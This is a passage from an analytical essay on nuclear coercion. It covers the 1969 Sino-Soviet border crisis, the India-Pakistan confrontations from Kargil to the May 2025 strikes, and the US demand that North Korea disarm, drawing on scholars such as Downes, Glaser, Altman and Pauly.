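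The demand was fairly small. Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to remove missiles that had been in Cuba for about six weeks. He did not ask Khrushchev to abandon Castro, end the alliance or give up any weapons at home. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba even gave Khrushchev much of what he said he had wanted. If Kennedy had demanded a new government in Havana, giving in would have hurt Khrushchev far more, and he could not have called any part of the bargain a success.

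The offer to remove the Jupiters probably mattered less than the promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev had been willing to settle without it on October 26. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that on October 28 he had already told his colleagues they must retreat when Dobrynin's report of the secret offer reached their meeting. The offer made it easier for him to defend a decision he had apparently already made. But Kennedy could not have known this. A U-2 pilot was dead and his generals were pressing for an attack, so it was sensible to give up a few obsolete missiles rather than test whether Khrushchev would retreat without the offer.

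## The Soviet Union and China, 1969: threatening a small arsenal

Seven years after the Cuban crisis, the Soviet Union used nuclear threats to press China, its former ally, to return to talks about their border. It hinted that it might destroy China's nuclear facilities if China refused. China agreed to talk, but its leaders still expected an attack, so they fled Beijing and put their missiles on alert.

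### The ambush on Zhenbao

Both countries claimed some small, uninhabited islands in the Ussuri River, which forms part of their border. On the night of March 1, 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers crept onto one of them, Zhenbao, and hid in foxholes. The next morning a smaller group of Chinese guards marched towards the island shouting Maoist slogans. When Soviet border guards came to order them off, the front row of Chinese scattered and the row behind opened fire. About thirty Soviet soldiers died.

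The Soviet Union had been sending troops to the border, and in 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), China's leader, Mao Zedong, probably meant the attack to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. But Soviet leaders concluded that a government willing to attack a much stronger nuclear power might do almost anything. On March 15 the two sides fought again on Zhenbao, this time with Soviet tanks and rocket launchers.

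Moscow then asked for talks. On March 21 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Two formal notes also failed to start talks. In May China said it would negotiate if Moscow first admitted that the tsars had forced unequal border treaties on China. Moscow had rejected this condition in 1964, and Beijing surely knew Moscow would reject it again.

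The Soviet demand was compellent because it required China to end its refusal to talk and, in practice, to drop its condition for talks. But the demand was small, since Moscow was not asking China to give up any land.

### Fewer than ten missiles

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. The CIA estimated that by 1969 China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers that could deliver one. Mao told a visitor in November 1968 that China was, in a sense, "still a non-nuclear power".

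China therefore threatened to answer a nuclear attack with a long land war. Most Soviet military specialists did not fear Chinese nuclear retaliation, but the Politburo feared the Chinese army. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled the Politburo's "nightmare vision of invasion by millions of Chinese". China's infantry was a rough substitute for the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the Soviet army had been during the American nuclear monopoly.

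### June and August

Downes and Glaser count two nuclear threats. In June the Soviet Union moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, where they practised attacking mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. China still refused to drop its condition. Its premier, Zhou Enlai, had dismissed earlier Soviet moves as "an empty show of strength", and in July four Chinese marshals reported that a major war was unlikely. Moscow had also weakened its own threats by calling reports of a nuclear threat a "provocative false rumor" after it had boasted about its nuclear rockets in Mandarin radio broadcasts in March.

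The second threat came in August. On August 13 Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, in western China. Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials asked foreign Communist parties similar questions. On August 27 Richard Helms, the CIA director, told reporters that the Soviet Union had been sounding out Eastern European governments about such an attack.

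Gerson thinks this news did most to convince Beijing, because a state would hardly discuss such an attack with other governments unless it was serious. The State Department, however, doubted that Davydov knew what Soviet leaders were planning, and put the chance of an attack at "substantially less than fifty-fifty".

The timing also leaves some doubt about how much Helms's disclosure mattered. On August 27 the Chinese leadership set up a group to plan the evacuation of cities. American newspapers reported Helms's remarks on August 28, and Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, so the Chinese decision may have come before the news did. The soundings probably mattered, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the ambush in Xinjiang, which had just surprised Mao. Soviet nuclear superiority alone cannot explain why China gave way after August, since it had been just as great in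 June.

### The attack that never came

Kosygin and Zhou met at Beijing airport on September 11. Some Chinese leaders feared that Kosygin's plane would be full of commandos, a trick the Soviet Union had used in Czechoslovakia. Zhou warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. Kosygin said that his country did not want a war, but when Chinese leaders studied the minutes, they noticed that he had never ruled out a nuclear strike.

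A few days later Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with close ties to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear test site, the world would learn of it only afterwards. China carried out two nuclear tests in late September. On October 7 it formally agreed to border talks and dropped its condition about the treaties.

The agreement did not calm China's leaders. They had expected an attack on October 1, China's national day. When none came, they decided the attack would come with the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators. Mao left for Wuhan, remarking that if they all stayed in Beijing, "one atom bomb would kill many". Lin Biao, the defence minister, went to Suzhou. On October 18, without Mao's prior approval, Lin ordered the armed forces to disperse their heavy weapons and the missile troops to prepare for launch. His order included a type of missile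 not yet in service. This is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). Lin refused to sleep until the Soviet plane had landed safely, and talks began on October 20.

The most dangerous moment came after China had given in, because Moscow had convinced Beijing that it might attack, but not that it would hold back if China complied. Chinese leaders suspected that the talks they had agreed to were cover for an attack.

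### A feeble success?

Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that the Soviet Union made a credible nuclear threat, but write that if this was a success for nuclear coercion, "it is a feeble one". China conceded almost nothing once the talks began, and a final settlement took decades. The Hoover Institution likewise says that neither side gained anything meaningful.

Downes and Glaser reply that Moscow had demanded talks and got them. Moscow stopped making nuclear threats in October, so China's later stubbornness cannot count as a failure of those threats.

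The Soviet threat brought China to the talks, but Sechser and Fuhrmann are right that this was a modest demand. Suppose attending talks would be a loss of 1 for China and a war would be a loss of 1,000. By Powell's formula, China should agree to talk once it sees a 0.1 percent risk of war. If giving up territory would be a loss of 50, it should hold out until the risk reaches 5 percent. China could also attend the talks and refuse every proposal, which is roughly what it did. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a frightening threat can win a small, reversible concession, but poor evidence that the Soviet threat could have won land.

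The Soviet Union may have gained more than the border talks. Its leaders feared a Chinese invasion, and the nuclear crisis ended when the talks began. But Mao had ordered his forces in March to stop fighting, so he may never have planned to invade.

China may have had another reason to negotiate. The political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho points out that Romanian diplomats had told Beijing that President Nixon wanted better relations, and that Chinese officials thought talks with Moscow would help achieve them. Downes and Glaser answer that Cho has no direct evidence of Mao's reasoning, and that the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians do not mention Nixon's message. The American opening may have made talks more attractive, but it does not explain why China built air-raid shelters, and Cho himself accepts that the August threat had an immediate effect.

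### Using weapons before losing them

A threat to destroy a small arsenal can be easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war against a large one, because the attacker may hope to escape retaliation. In the earlier example, a compeller that stood to gain 10 and lose 1,000 in a war would accept a risk of war of up to about 1 percent. If it could destroy most of the target's weapons first and lose only 50, it would accept a risk of up to about 17 percent (10/60).

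The same threat gives the target a reason to use its weapons before it loses them. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the target would lose 1,000 if it waited and was attacked, and nothing if no attack came. Firing first would make war certain but might destroy some of the attacking forces, reducing its loss to 900. Firing first would then make sense only if the target thought an attack was more than 90 percent likely. Ten Chinese missiles would have done little to weaken a Soviet attack, so China would have needed to be almost certain of being attacked. Some of its leaders were close to that level of certainty in October 1969.

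A much less frightened target may still take less drastic precautions, and these are dangerous too. It can take its missiles out of storage, fit warheads to them and scatter them around the country, which makes accidents more likely. Gerson points out that Moscow might have detected Lin's preparations, mistaken them for the start of an attack and struck first.

Leaders who expect to die in the first strike may also let lower-ranking commanders launch without their approval. This makes retaliation more certain, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. China did not do this in 1969, as Lin insisted that Mao approve any launch. North Korea has since passed a law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

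### China's arsenal in 2026

China is no longer such an easy target. The table gives estimates from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| Type | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles of intercontinental range | 475 | 409 |
| Land-based missiles of intermediate range (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
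| Warheads for weapons not yet in service | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

These numbers are uncertain. About 320 of the intercontinental launchers are silos in three new fields in China's northern deserts. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. They can reproduce the Pentagon's total, in the low 600s, only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so their own estimate of 620 is not a fully independent check on it. They think only about 34 warheads may have been on missiles in January 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

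A larger arsenal is much harder to destroy completely. If each missile had a 5 percent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, a state with ten missiles would have a 40 percent chance of keeping at least one. With a hundred missiles, the chance would be over 99 percent. In reality, the missiles' chances of survival are not fully independent, since an attack on the command system could disable many at once. But China also hides mobile launchers in tunnels across its mountains, and Kristensen and colleagues think no attacker could stop China from retaliating with at least some of these launchers.

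Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that the nuclear expert Tong Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a belief that China's perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness. If he is right, threats against a small arsenal may work for only a few years, because they encourage its owner to build a bigger one.

### Escalation that nobody intends

A state can also endanger its opponent's nuclear forces without meaning to. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that NATO, in a conventional war, might destroy radars and submarines that the Soviet nuclear deterrent depended on. Soviet leaders might then think that NATO was trying to disarm them, and use nuclear weapons while they still could.

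Caitlin Talmadge applied this argument to a war between the United States and China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). To win, American forces would probably attack Chinese submarines, missile units and command systems, some of which also serve China's nuclear forces. The DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and perhaps a third of its launchers have a nuclear role. American pilots hunting the conventional launchers could easily destroy some of the nuclear ones. Talmadge worried less about the physical damage than about what Chinese leaders would think it revealed about American intentions. The events of 1969 give this worry some support. Chinese leaders distrusted Kosygin's assurances partly because no senior officials had met him at the airport when he flew home.

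China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. But Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately that China might use them if conventional weapons struck its nuclear forces. They also describe a 2021 exercise in which a Chinese missile unit learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander launched his missiles at once instead of trying to escape. It is unclear whether the unit's role was nuclear or conventional.

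Several scholars think the danger is smaller than Talmadge suggests. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms-control specialist, argued in 2022 that the risk was extremely low because enough of China's nuclear forces would survive accidental conventional attacks, and China's tight central control would help prevent a hasty launch. China's new silo fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones damaged some of its nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, although it had many other nuclear weapons left.

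These are good reasons to doubt that China would fire simply because it had lost some missiles. They apply less if its leaders mistake a conventional campaign for the start of a disarming strike. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel interviewed Chinese strategists for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) and found that most doubted anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, which should make China reluctant to start one. But the strategists were also confident that a war with the United States would stay conventional, and Cunningham and Fravel warn that this confidence could keep China from noticing when it was close to nuclear war.

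## India and Pakistan, 1999–2025: seizing ground and demanding its return

In 1999 Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied Indian mountain posts in Kashmir, a region that both countries claim. Both had tested nuclear weapons the year before. India recovered the posts in about two months. Since then it has used military pressure, most heavily in 2001–02 and 2025, to try to make Pakistan stop supporting militants who attack Indian targets, with much less success.

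### Taking without asking

A robber with a gun can shoot a man and take his wallet, or demand the wallet and threaten to shoot. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, adds a third option, the fait accompli, in which the robber grabs the wallet and bets that its owner won't fight to get it back. Altman considers this viable only when the aim is limited.

A state that seizes its neighbour's hill does not need the credible threat it would need to make the neighbour hand it over. Such a threat becomes useful afterwards, when the state wants to keep the hill. The neighbour would then have to escalate to get it back, as the Western powers would have had to do to reverse the Berlin Wall once it was up.

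Seizing the hill is still a gamble. Suppose a state would gain 10 by keeping the hill and lose 30 by being thrown off. Seizing it makes sense only if the neighbour is more than 75 percent likely to put up with it. Demanding the hill and being refused might do the state less harm, but the demand would also warn the neighbour to send troops there.

States have often taken this gamble. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized part of another's territory by fait accompli, and 13 in which a state gave up territory under threat.

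These counts include only gains, so they don't show how often each method works when a state tries it. States may have made few demands for territory because they expected their neighbours to refuse. The counts also give equal weight to an empty island and the Sudetenland, which Czechoslovakia gave up to Germany in 1938 with some three million inhabitants. Still, they suggest that a state that wants land seldom gets it by demanding it.

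Altman found 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims. He later found that seizures are more likely to lead to war if people live on the land or the owner has troops there, and the Falklands had both residents and troops.

Seizing territory as a fait accompli is a gamble that fails often enough to be dangerous. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, miscalculated faits accomplis have set off many of the wars since 1945. The book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, and traces many of them to domestic politics, military officers' ambitions or leaders' concern for their image. When Altman gave his 2018 talk, nuclear powers had fought each other twice, at Zhenbao and at Kargil, and each fight began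 when soldiers slipped onto a small piece of disputed ground.

### Kargil, 1999

The Line of Control separates the Indian and Pakistani armies in Kashmir. Near the town of Kargil it runs through mountains so high that Indian troops used to leave some of their posts each winter. In early 1999 soldiers of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry crossed the line and moved into the empty posts. According to Joeck's *The Indo-Pakistani Nuclear Confrontation* (2008), they occupied a 200-kilometre stretch. The University of Texas' *India Update* notes that they overlooked the road from Srinagar to Leh from heights above 14,000 feet. India used that road to supply its troops on the Siachen Glacier, which Pakistan also claims.

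Shepherds came across the intruders in May. Pakistan claimed they were local freedom fighters, and Indian commanders took some time to discover how many posts they had lost.

Pakistan's reasons for expecting to keep the posts are less clear. A common explanation is that it thought its nuclear weapons would deter India from a large counter-attack and make other countries rush to stop the fighting, and that a ceasefire would then leave Pakistani troops where they were. *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella* (Tellis, Fair and Medby, 2001) lists a desire to exploit the new nuclear capability among Pakistan's likely motives. It infers these motives from Pakistani writings and public statements, and warns that nobody could yet be certain of the real ones.

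Joeck doubts this explanation. He concludes that the few officers who planned the operation apparently gave no thought to the role nuclear weapons would play. They seem to have reasoned from Siachen, a glacier India had seized in 1984. Pakistan tried for years to push the Indians off it and then decided that doing so would take a major offensive. The planners assumed that India would reach the same conclusion about Kargil. Joeck's account is more direct evidence because it rests partly on research into what the planners believed, though officers have an obvious reason to deny that they gambled with nuclear war.

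According to *The Kargil Conflict*, an encyclopedia article, local forces on Pakistan's side had captured the Kargil heights once before, during the first Kashmir war in the late 1940s. India immediately sent a brigade-sized force to retake Kargil and reopen the road. The units that later became part of the Northern Light Infantry remembered the capture, but their commanders seem to have overlooked the Indian response.

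### How India got the posts back

India responded with infantry and artillery, and in late May it added aircraft. J. N. Dixit, whom Joeck describes as a key member of the government's crisis committee, thought using the air force could spread the war beyond Kashmir. The government accepted that risk but ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control. Indian troops therefore had to attack up almost vertical slopes instead of cutting the Pakistanis' supply lines from behind, which would have been easier. The air force lost two fighters and a helicopter in the first days, and more than 500 Indian soldiers died in the war. But by early July, Indian troops had retaken several of the most important peaks.

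Both governments gave some thought to nuclear weapons. On May 31 Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not "hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. India's army chief, V. P. Malik, later wrote that India had moved some of its missiles after reports of activity at Pakistani launch sites. According to the news report *Kargil war*, Bruce Riedel, who was working on South Asia at the White House, has claimed that the CIA told President Clinton on July 4 that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for possible use. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, called such claims preposterous, saying the weapons were not yet operational.

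The United States blamed Pakistan. Talbott (2004), in *Back from nuclear brink*, recalls that Clinton made withdrawal from Kargil a condition of the American diplomatic involvement that Pakistan had long wanted. Washington also announced that most of the roughly 700 men who had crossed the Line of Control belonged to the Pakistani army, which undermined Pakistan's claim that they were freedom fighters. Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, flew to Washington on July 4 and agreed to pull back. In return, Clinton promised only to take a personal interest in getting India and Pakistan to talk again.

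The effect of American pressure is hard to separate from that of the Indian attacks, since Indian troops captured Tiger Hill, one of the main peaks, on the day Sharif met Clinton. Musharraf insisted that the military position was favourable and that he could not understand why Sharif was in such a hurry. He was not a neutral witness, because he commanded the failing operation. But Sharif had good reason to fear his own army, which overthrew him in October.

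### Why this seizure failed

By Altman's measures, the Kargil posts should have been fairly safe to take, since nobody lived there and the Indian soldiers had left for the winter. But Pakistan took too many posts for India to dismiss the loss as a border incident, and their position above the road made them far more valuable than the land itself. If India had accepted the loss, Pakistan could have kept threatening supplies to India's troops at Siachen.

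India also had an option between accepting the loss and starting a general war. It could fight for each peak from its own side of the line, adding a little risk each time, and Pakistan would have had to widen the war to stop it. Because Pakistan denied that its troops were there, it could not easily reinforce them openly or use its air force to protect them. But the denial may have made it easier for Pakistan to withdraw, since Sharif could describe the withdrawal as an appeal to freedom fighters to leave.

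Nuclear weapons may have kept the Kargil war small, and many Pakistanis came to believe that the weapons had forced India to limit it. Joeck asks why, if so, they stopped India from crossing the Line of Control but not from using its air force. India might have stayed on its own side even without them, because doing so won it a lot of foreign sympathy. Riedel, in *How the 1999 Kargil conflict redefined US-India ties*, credits Clinton's intervention with preparing the way for much warmer relations between the two countries.

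### Ten months at the border, 2001–02

Tellis and colleagues interviewed officials and officers on both sides in late 2000. They concluded that Pakistan had learned that open operations like Kargil did it too much harm abroad, but had not given up on violence. They expected it to keep supporting militants. That support was a harder problem for India than Kargil, because India could not end it by retaking ground.

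On December 13, 2001, gunmen attacked India's parliament, killing several guards. India concluded that they had Pakistani support. It sent more than half a million men to the border and demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men and stop militants from crossing the Line of Control. The twenty included Masood Azhar, the founder of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, and Dawood Ibrahim, an Indian gangster accused of organising the 1993 bombings in Bombay.

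Musharraf, by then president, answered on television on January 12, 2002. He denounced terrorism, banned the groups Jaish-e-Mohammed and Lashkar-e-Taiba, and said that no organisation could commit terrorism in the name of Kashmir. The police arrested about 2,000 people. But he refused to hand over any Pakistani, and Pakistan denied that it was sheltering the Indians on the list.

The speech made it hard for India to attack, and by then India had lost the chance to strike quickly because its war plans relied on heavy armoured formations that took weeks to reach the border. The United States, whose troops were fighting in Afghanistan, needed Pakistan's army on the Afghan frontier and urged India to be patient. Joeck reports that Pakistan's leaders thought India was mainly trying to influence Washington and London, and saw the build-up as a substitute for war. Meanwhile, the general in charge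 of Pakistan's nuclear weapons told two visiting Italian scholars that Pakistan might use them if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised its politics.

In May gunmen killed soldiers' families at an Indian army camp at Kaluchak, in Jammu, and war again looked likely. The United States and Britain advised their citizens to leave the area. This angered India, which privately accused Washington of giving in to terrorism. India still did not attack. In June Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, announced that Musharraf had agreed to end the infiltration "permanently".

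Infiltration fell that summer and then picked up again. Pakistan released most of the people it had arrested and never handed India any of the twenty men, and the banned groups reappeared under new names. In October India began to withdraw its troops. Nearly 800 Indian soldiers had died without a war, many while laying mines or in accidents. In 2008 gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people in Mumbai.

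Of India's two demands, controlling infiltration was easier for Pakistan to meet for a while and then stop. Handing over Azhar would have been public and irreversible. Pakistan gave up much less by promising to control infiltration, because nobody can watch every path across the mountains, and any militant who got through might have crossed without official help. Pakistan chose to make that promise, and made it to the Americans, who had their own reasons to accept it.

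The pressure was also expensive for India to keep up. India could not keep its army at the border indefinitely, and Pakistan could wait for it to leave. The mobilisation probably helped bring about Musharraf's speech and the fall in infiltration that summer, so India may have gained something, but not much for ten months of effort.

### Four days in May 2025

After 2002 India looked for ways to strike faster and on a smaller scale. In 2016 it said its soldiers had raided militant bases just across the Line of Control. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a site at Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistan responded with an air raid, shot down an Indian jet and returned the captured pilot.

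On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement. The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers the two countries share. It attached a compellent demand with no deadline, saying the suspension would last until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism.

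On May 7 India fired missiles at what it called nine terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The sites included the headquarters of Jaish-e-Mohammed in Bahawalpur and of Lashkar-e-Taiba in Muridke, both in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. India said it had avoided military targets and did not want to escalate. Pakistan said the missiles had killed civilians and that it had shot down several Indian aircraft. India later admitted losing some aircraft but did not say how many.

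The two sides then attacked each other with drones and missiles. On May 10 India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one at Rawalpindi, near the army's headquarters and the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases and said that the body that controls those weapons would meet, but its defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. That afternoon President Trump announced a ceasefire and credited American mediation. Pakistan thanked him, but India said that the two armies had agreed to the ceasefire between themselves after a Pakistani general telephoned his Indian counterpart.

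The ceasefire did not require Pakistan to act against militants. Later that month, India's defence minister said Pakistan should hand over Azhar and Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, if it was serious about talks. By the end of 2025, Pakistan had handed over neither man, and the treaty was still suspended.

India had shown that it could bomb a nuclear-armed neighbour's heartland, and even its air bases, without starting a nuclear war. This is limited evidence that such attacks are safe, because the fighting lasted only four days and nobody knows what Pakistan would have done in a second week. India also kept well away from the four dangers the Pakistani general described in 2002, since it did not invade or try to destroy Pakistan's forces or government.

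The same restraint limited what India could obtain. Militants can rebuild a headquarters, and Pakistan's army might lose much more by publicly abandoning groups it has supported for decades than from a few days of air strikes. The conflict also made the army more popular at home, and its chief, Asim Munir, became a field marshal within two weeks. India gave Pakistan little assurance that it would stop attacking if Pakistan complied, because Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India had only paused its operations.

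The strikes may have deterred some attacks, though it is hard to detect attacks that never happened. India also announced that it would treat any future act of terror as an act of war. In November 2025 a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. Indian police linked the suspects to Jaish-e-Mohammed, but India did not strike Pakistan. It may have lacked proof that Pakistani officials were involved, or decided that another round of fighting was too risky.

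The suspension of the water treaty may be a more lasting form of pressure. India can keep it up cheaply and lift it if Pakistan complies, whereas an army at the border gets more expensive every month. But India has too few dams on the western rivers to hold back much of their water, and building more would take years. Pakistan has said it would regard any attempt to stop or divert its share as an act of war.

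## North Korea, 2017–2019: demanding that a state disarm

In 2017 the United States demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and the two governments exchanged threats of war. The following year President Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, who promised to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". Kim kept the weapons and has since said he will not bargain over them. This was a larger demand than India's that Pakistan hand over twenty men and abandon some militants, because the weapons protected North Korea's government from attack.

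### Fire and fury

American governments had been trying to stop North Korea's nuclear programme since the 1990s. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and by 2017 it had perhaps a few dozen warheads. Its missiles could reach South Korea and Japan, but it had not shown that a warhead aimed at the American mainland could survive re-entry into the atmosphere. In March 2017 the Trump administration announced a policy of "maximum pressure", which combined sanctions with talk of military action.

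Ohnishi's *Compellence and Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter from a Japanese defence institute, traces the threats that followed. In August Trump said further North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". North Korea talked of firing missiles around the American island of Guam. In September it tested what it called a hydrogen bomb, and Trump told the United Nations that he would "totally destroy" North Korea if he had to defend the United States or its allies. In late November North Korea tested a missile it said could reach anywhere in the continental United States.

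Newspapers then reported that the administration was considering a "bloody nose" strike, a limited attack on the nuclear programme. Bombing could not have disarmed North Korea completely. A study at the end of the Obama administration had concluded that the United States could destroy most of the nuclear weapons and sites it knew about, but would have to invade to get the rest.

There were also some frightening mistakes. In September 2017 American military families in South Korea received false orders to evacuate, and in January 2018 people in Hawaii received a false warning of an incoming missile. In theory, mishaps like these increase the pressure on both sides in a contest of brinkmanship, but these did not make North Korea offer to disarm.

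### Which threat went with which demand

Downes and Glaser classify the American and North Korean nuclear threats of 2017 as deterrent and leave them off their list of nuclear compellent threats. Ohnishi treats the crisis as compellence by both sides, because the United States demanded denuclearisation and North Korea demanded an end to America's "hostile policy".

Both demands were clearly compellent, but the purpose of the nuclear threats is less clear. Trump used his most violent language to deter things North Korea might do next, such as attacking an American ally. The demand to disarm relied more on sanctions and hints of a conventional attack. Downes and Glaser count only nuclear threats that back a demand for change, so they have good reason to exclude Trump's.

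But Trump's officials also kept saying that all options were on the table. James Mattis, the defence secretary, told North Korea to stop actions that could end its regime, by which Ohnishi thinks he meant developing nuclear weapons. Kim had little reason to distinguish between the two kinds of threat. The American demand failed on either reading, but if Downes and Glaser are right, we can learn less from that failure about what an explicit nuclear threat could achieve.

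### Singapore and Hanoi

In early 2018 Kim announced that he now had a deterrent against the United States. In March he offered, through South Korean envoys, to meet Trump, who agreed at once. Kim paused his nuclear and long-range missile tests and blew up tunnels at his nuclear test site. The two men met in Singapore on June 12 and signed a short statement, in which Trump promised security guarantees and Kim promised to work towards denuclearisation. Trump also suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

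The two sides meant different things by denuclearisation. The United States wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. North Korea took the term to also include the United States withdrawing its nuclear protection from South Korea, and it wanted to proceed in steps, with some sanctions relief at each one.

At a second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, his best-known nuclear complex, if the United States agreed to lift the most damaging United Nations sanctions. Trump wanted Kim to give up much more of the nuclear programme in return for lifting those sanctions, and the summit ended without an agreement. The two met again that June at the border between the Koreas, but their officials never agreed on how North Korea would disarm.

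American pressure may have pushed Kim to negotiate, since his request for sanctions relief in Hanoi suggests that the sanctions hurt. He may also have felt safe enough to negotiate once he had tested a missile that could reach the United States. Either way, like China in 1969, he agreed to talk but gave up very little. Both sides made concessions they could reverse. In 2022, North Korea tested long-range missiles again, and the United States and South Korea resumed their large exercises.

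### Giving up the means to refuse

A state that meets a demand can usually still refuse the next one. Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba but kept the ones in the Soviet Union. If a state gives up its whole arsenal, the compeller knows the state has much less left with which to resist the next demand.

Powell's formula, which divides the target's loss from conceding by its loss from war, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose war would be a loss of 1,000 for North Korea's rulers, and being overthrown would be just as bad. If disarming only hurt their pride, a loss of 10, they should give way once the risk of war reached 1 percent. But if they also thought disarming would give their enemies a 30 percent chance of overthrowing them, their expected loss would be 310, and they should hold out until the risk reached 31 percent. For them to give way at 5 percent, the United States would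 have to convince them that the chance of being overthrown was no more than 4 percent.

This example assumes that the weapons make the rulers completely safe. If they could lose power anyway, to a coup for instance, they would lose less by disarming. Still, the compeller's promise of restraint now matters far more than the pride the weapons bring.

North Korea would need that promise most after disarming, when the United States would have the least reason to keep it. Even a sincere president could not bind his successors. Trump had shown this by abandoning Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran five weeks before the Singapore summit.

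Disarming in stages would protect North Korea only until its remaining arsenal was too small to deter an attack. From then on, it would have to trust the United States. The Americans worried that North Korea would accept sanctions relief and stop disarming before it reached that point.

The United States tried to reassure North Korea by saying that it did not seek to overthrow the regime, bring about its collapse, hurry the reunification of Korea or send troops into the North. But according to Ohnishi, North Korean hackers had obtained American and South Korean war plans that included attacks on North Korea's leaders. A government that has read such plans will not be much reassured by a public promise, even though armed forces routinely plan for wars they don't intend to start.

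### What happened to Gaddafi

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, agreed to give up his nuclear programme. In a 2025 book whose introduction is titled *When Do Threats Work?*, the political scientist Reid Pauly finds that Gaddafi kept suspecting that the United States and Britain would attack him even if he disarmed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq made the threat of attack more believable, but Gaddafi responded by asking for more assurance.

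The American and British governments spent months reassuring Gaddafi. They kept people who might have wrecked the deal out of the talks. They also showed him intelligence about the black market that had supplied his nuclear programme, so he could see that confessing would reveal little they didn't already know. Eight years later, when Libyans rebelled against him, American and British aircraft helped to topple him. Rebels captured and killed him that October.

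In March 2011, before Gaddafi died, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 bargain as a way of disarming Libya before invading it. In the spring of 2018, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, suggested Libya as a model for North Korea, referring to the speed with which Libya had shipped its nuclear equipment abroad. North Korean officials replied angrily that their country was not Libya. Trump then said that what had happened to Libya could happen to North Korea if there was no deal, and he briefly cancelled the Singapore summit.

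Libya is an imperfect precedent. Gaddafi gave up a programme that had not produced a bomb, so he lost only the prospect of a deterrent. A bomb might have kept foreign aircraft away in 2011, but it would not have prevented the rebellion. The Western governments could also say that they had intervened to protect civilians, a reason unrelated to the nuclear bargain, although that distinction would do little to reassure a dictator. Libya's fate probably gave Kim another reason to keep his nuclear weapons, but it did not make North Korea want them, since the country had already tested two by 2009.

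Bargains were still possible after Gaddafi's fall, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. But the United States later abandoned that agreement. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in February Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Bulin suggests in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* that these two events influenced the changes North Korea made to its constitution that March.

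### The assurance dilemma

The Libyan negotiations illustrate what Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a compeller takes to make its threat believable also make its promise of restraint harder to believe. In late 2017 the United States had three aircraft carriers and their escorts in the Pacific. Their presence made an attack look more likely if Kim refused, but it also made it look as if the Americans might want to attack whatever he did.

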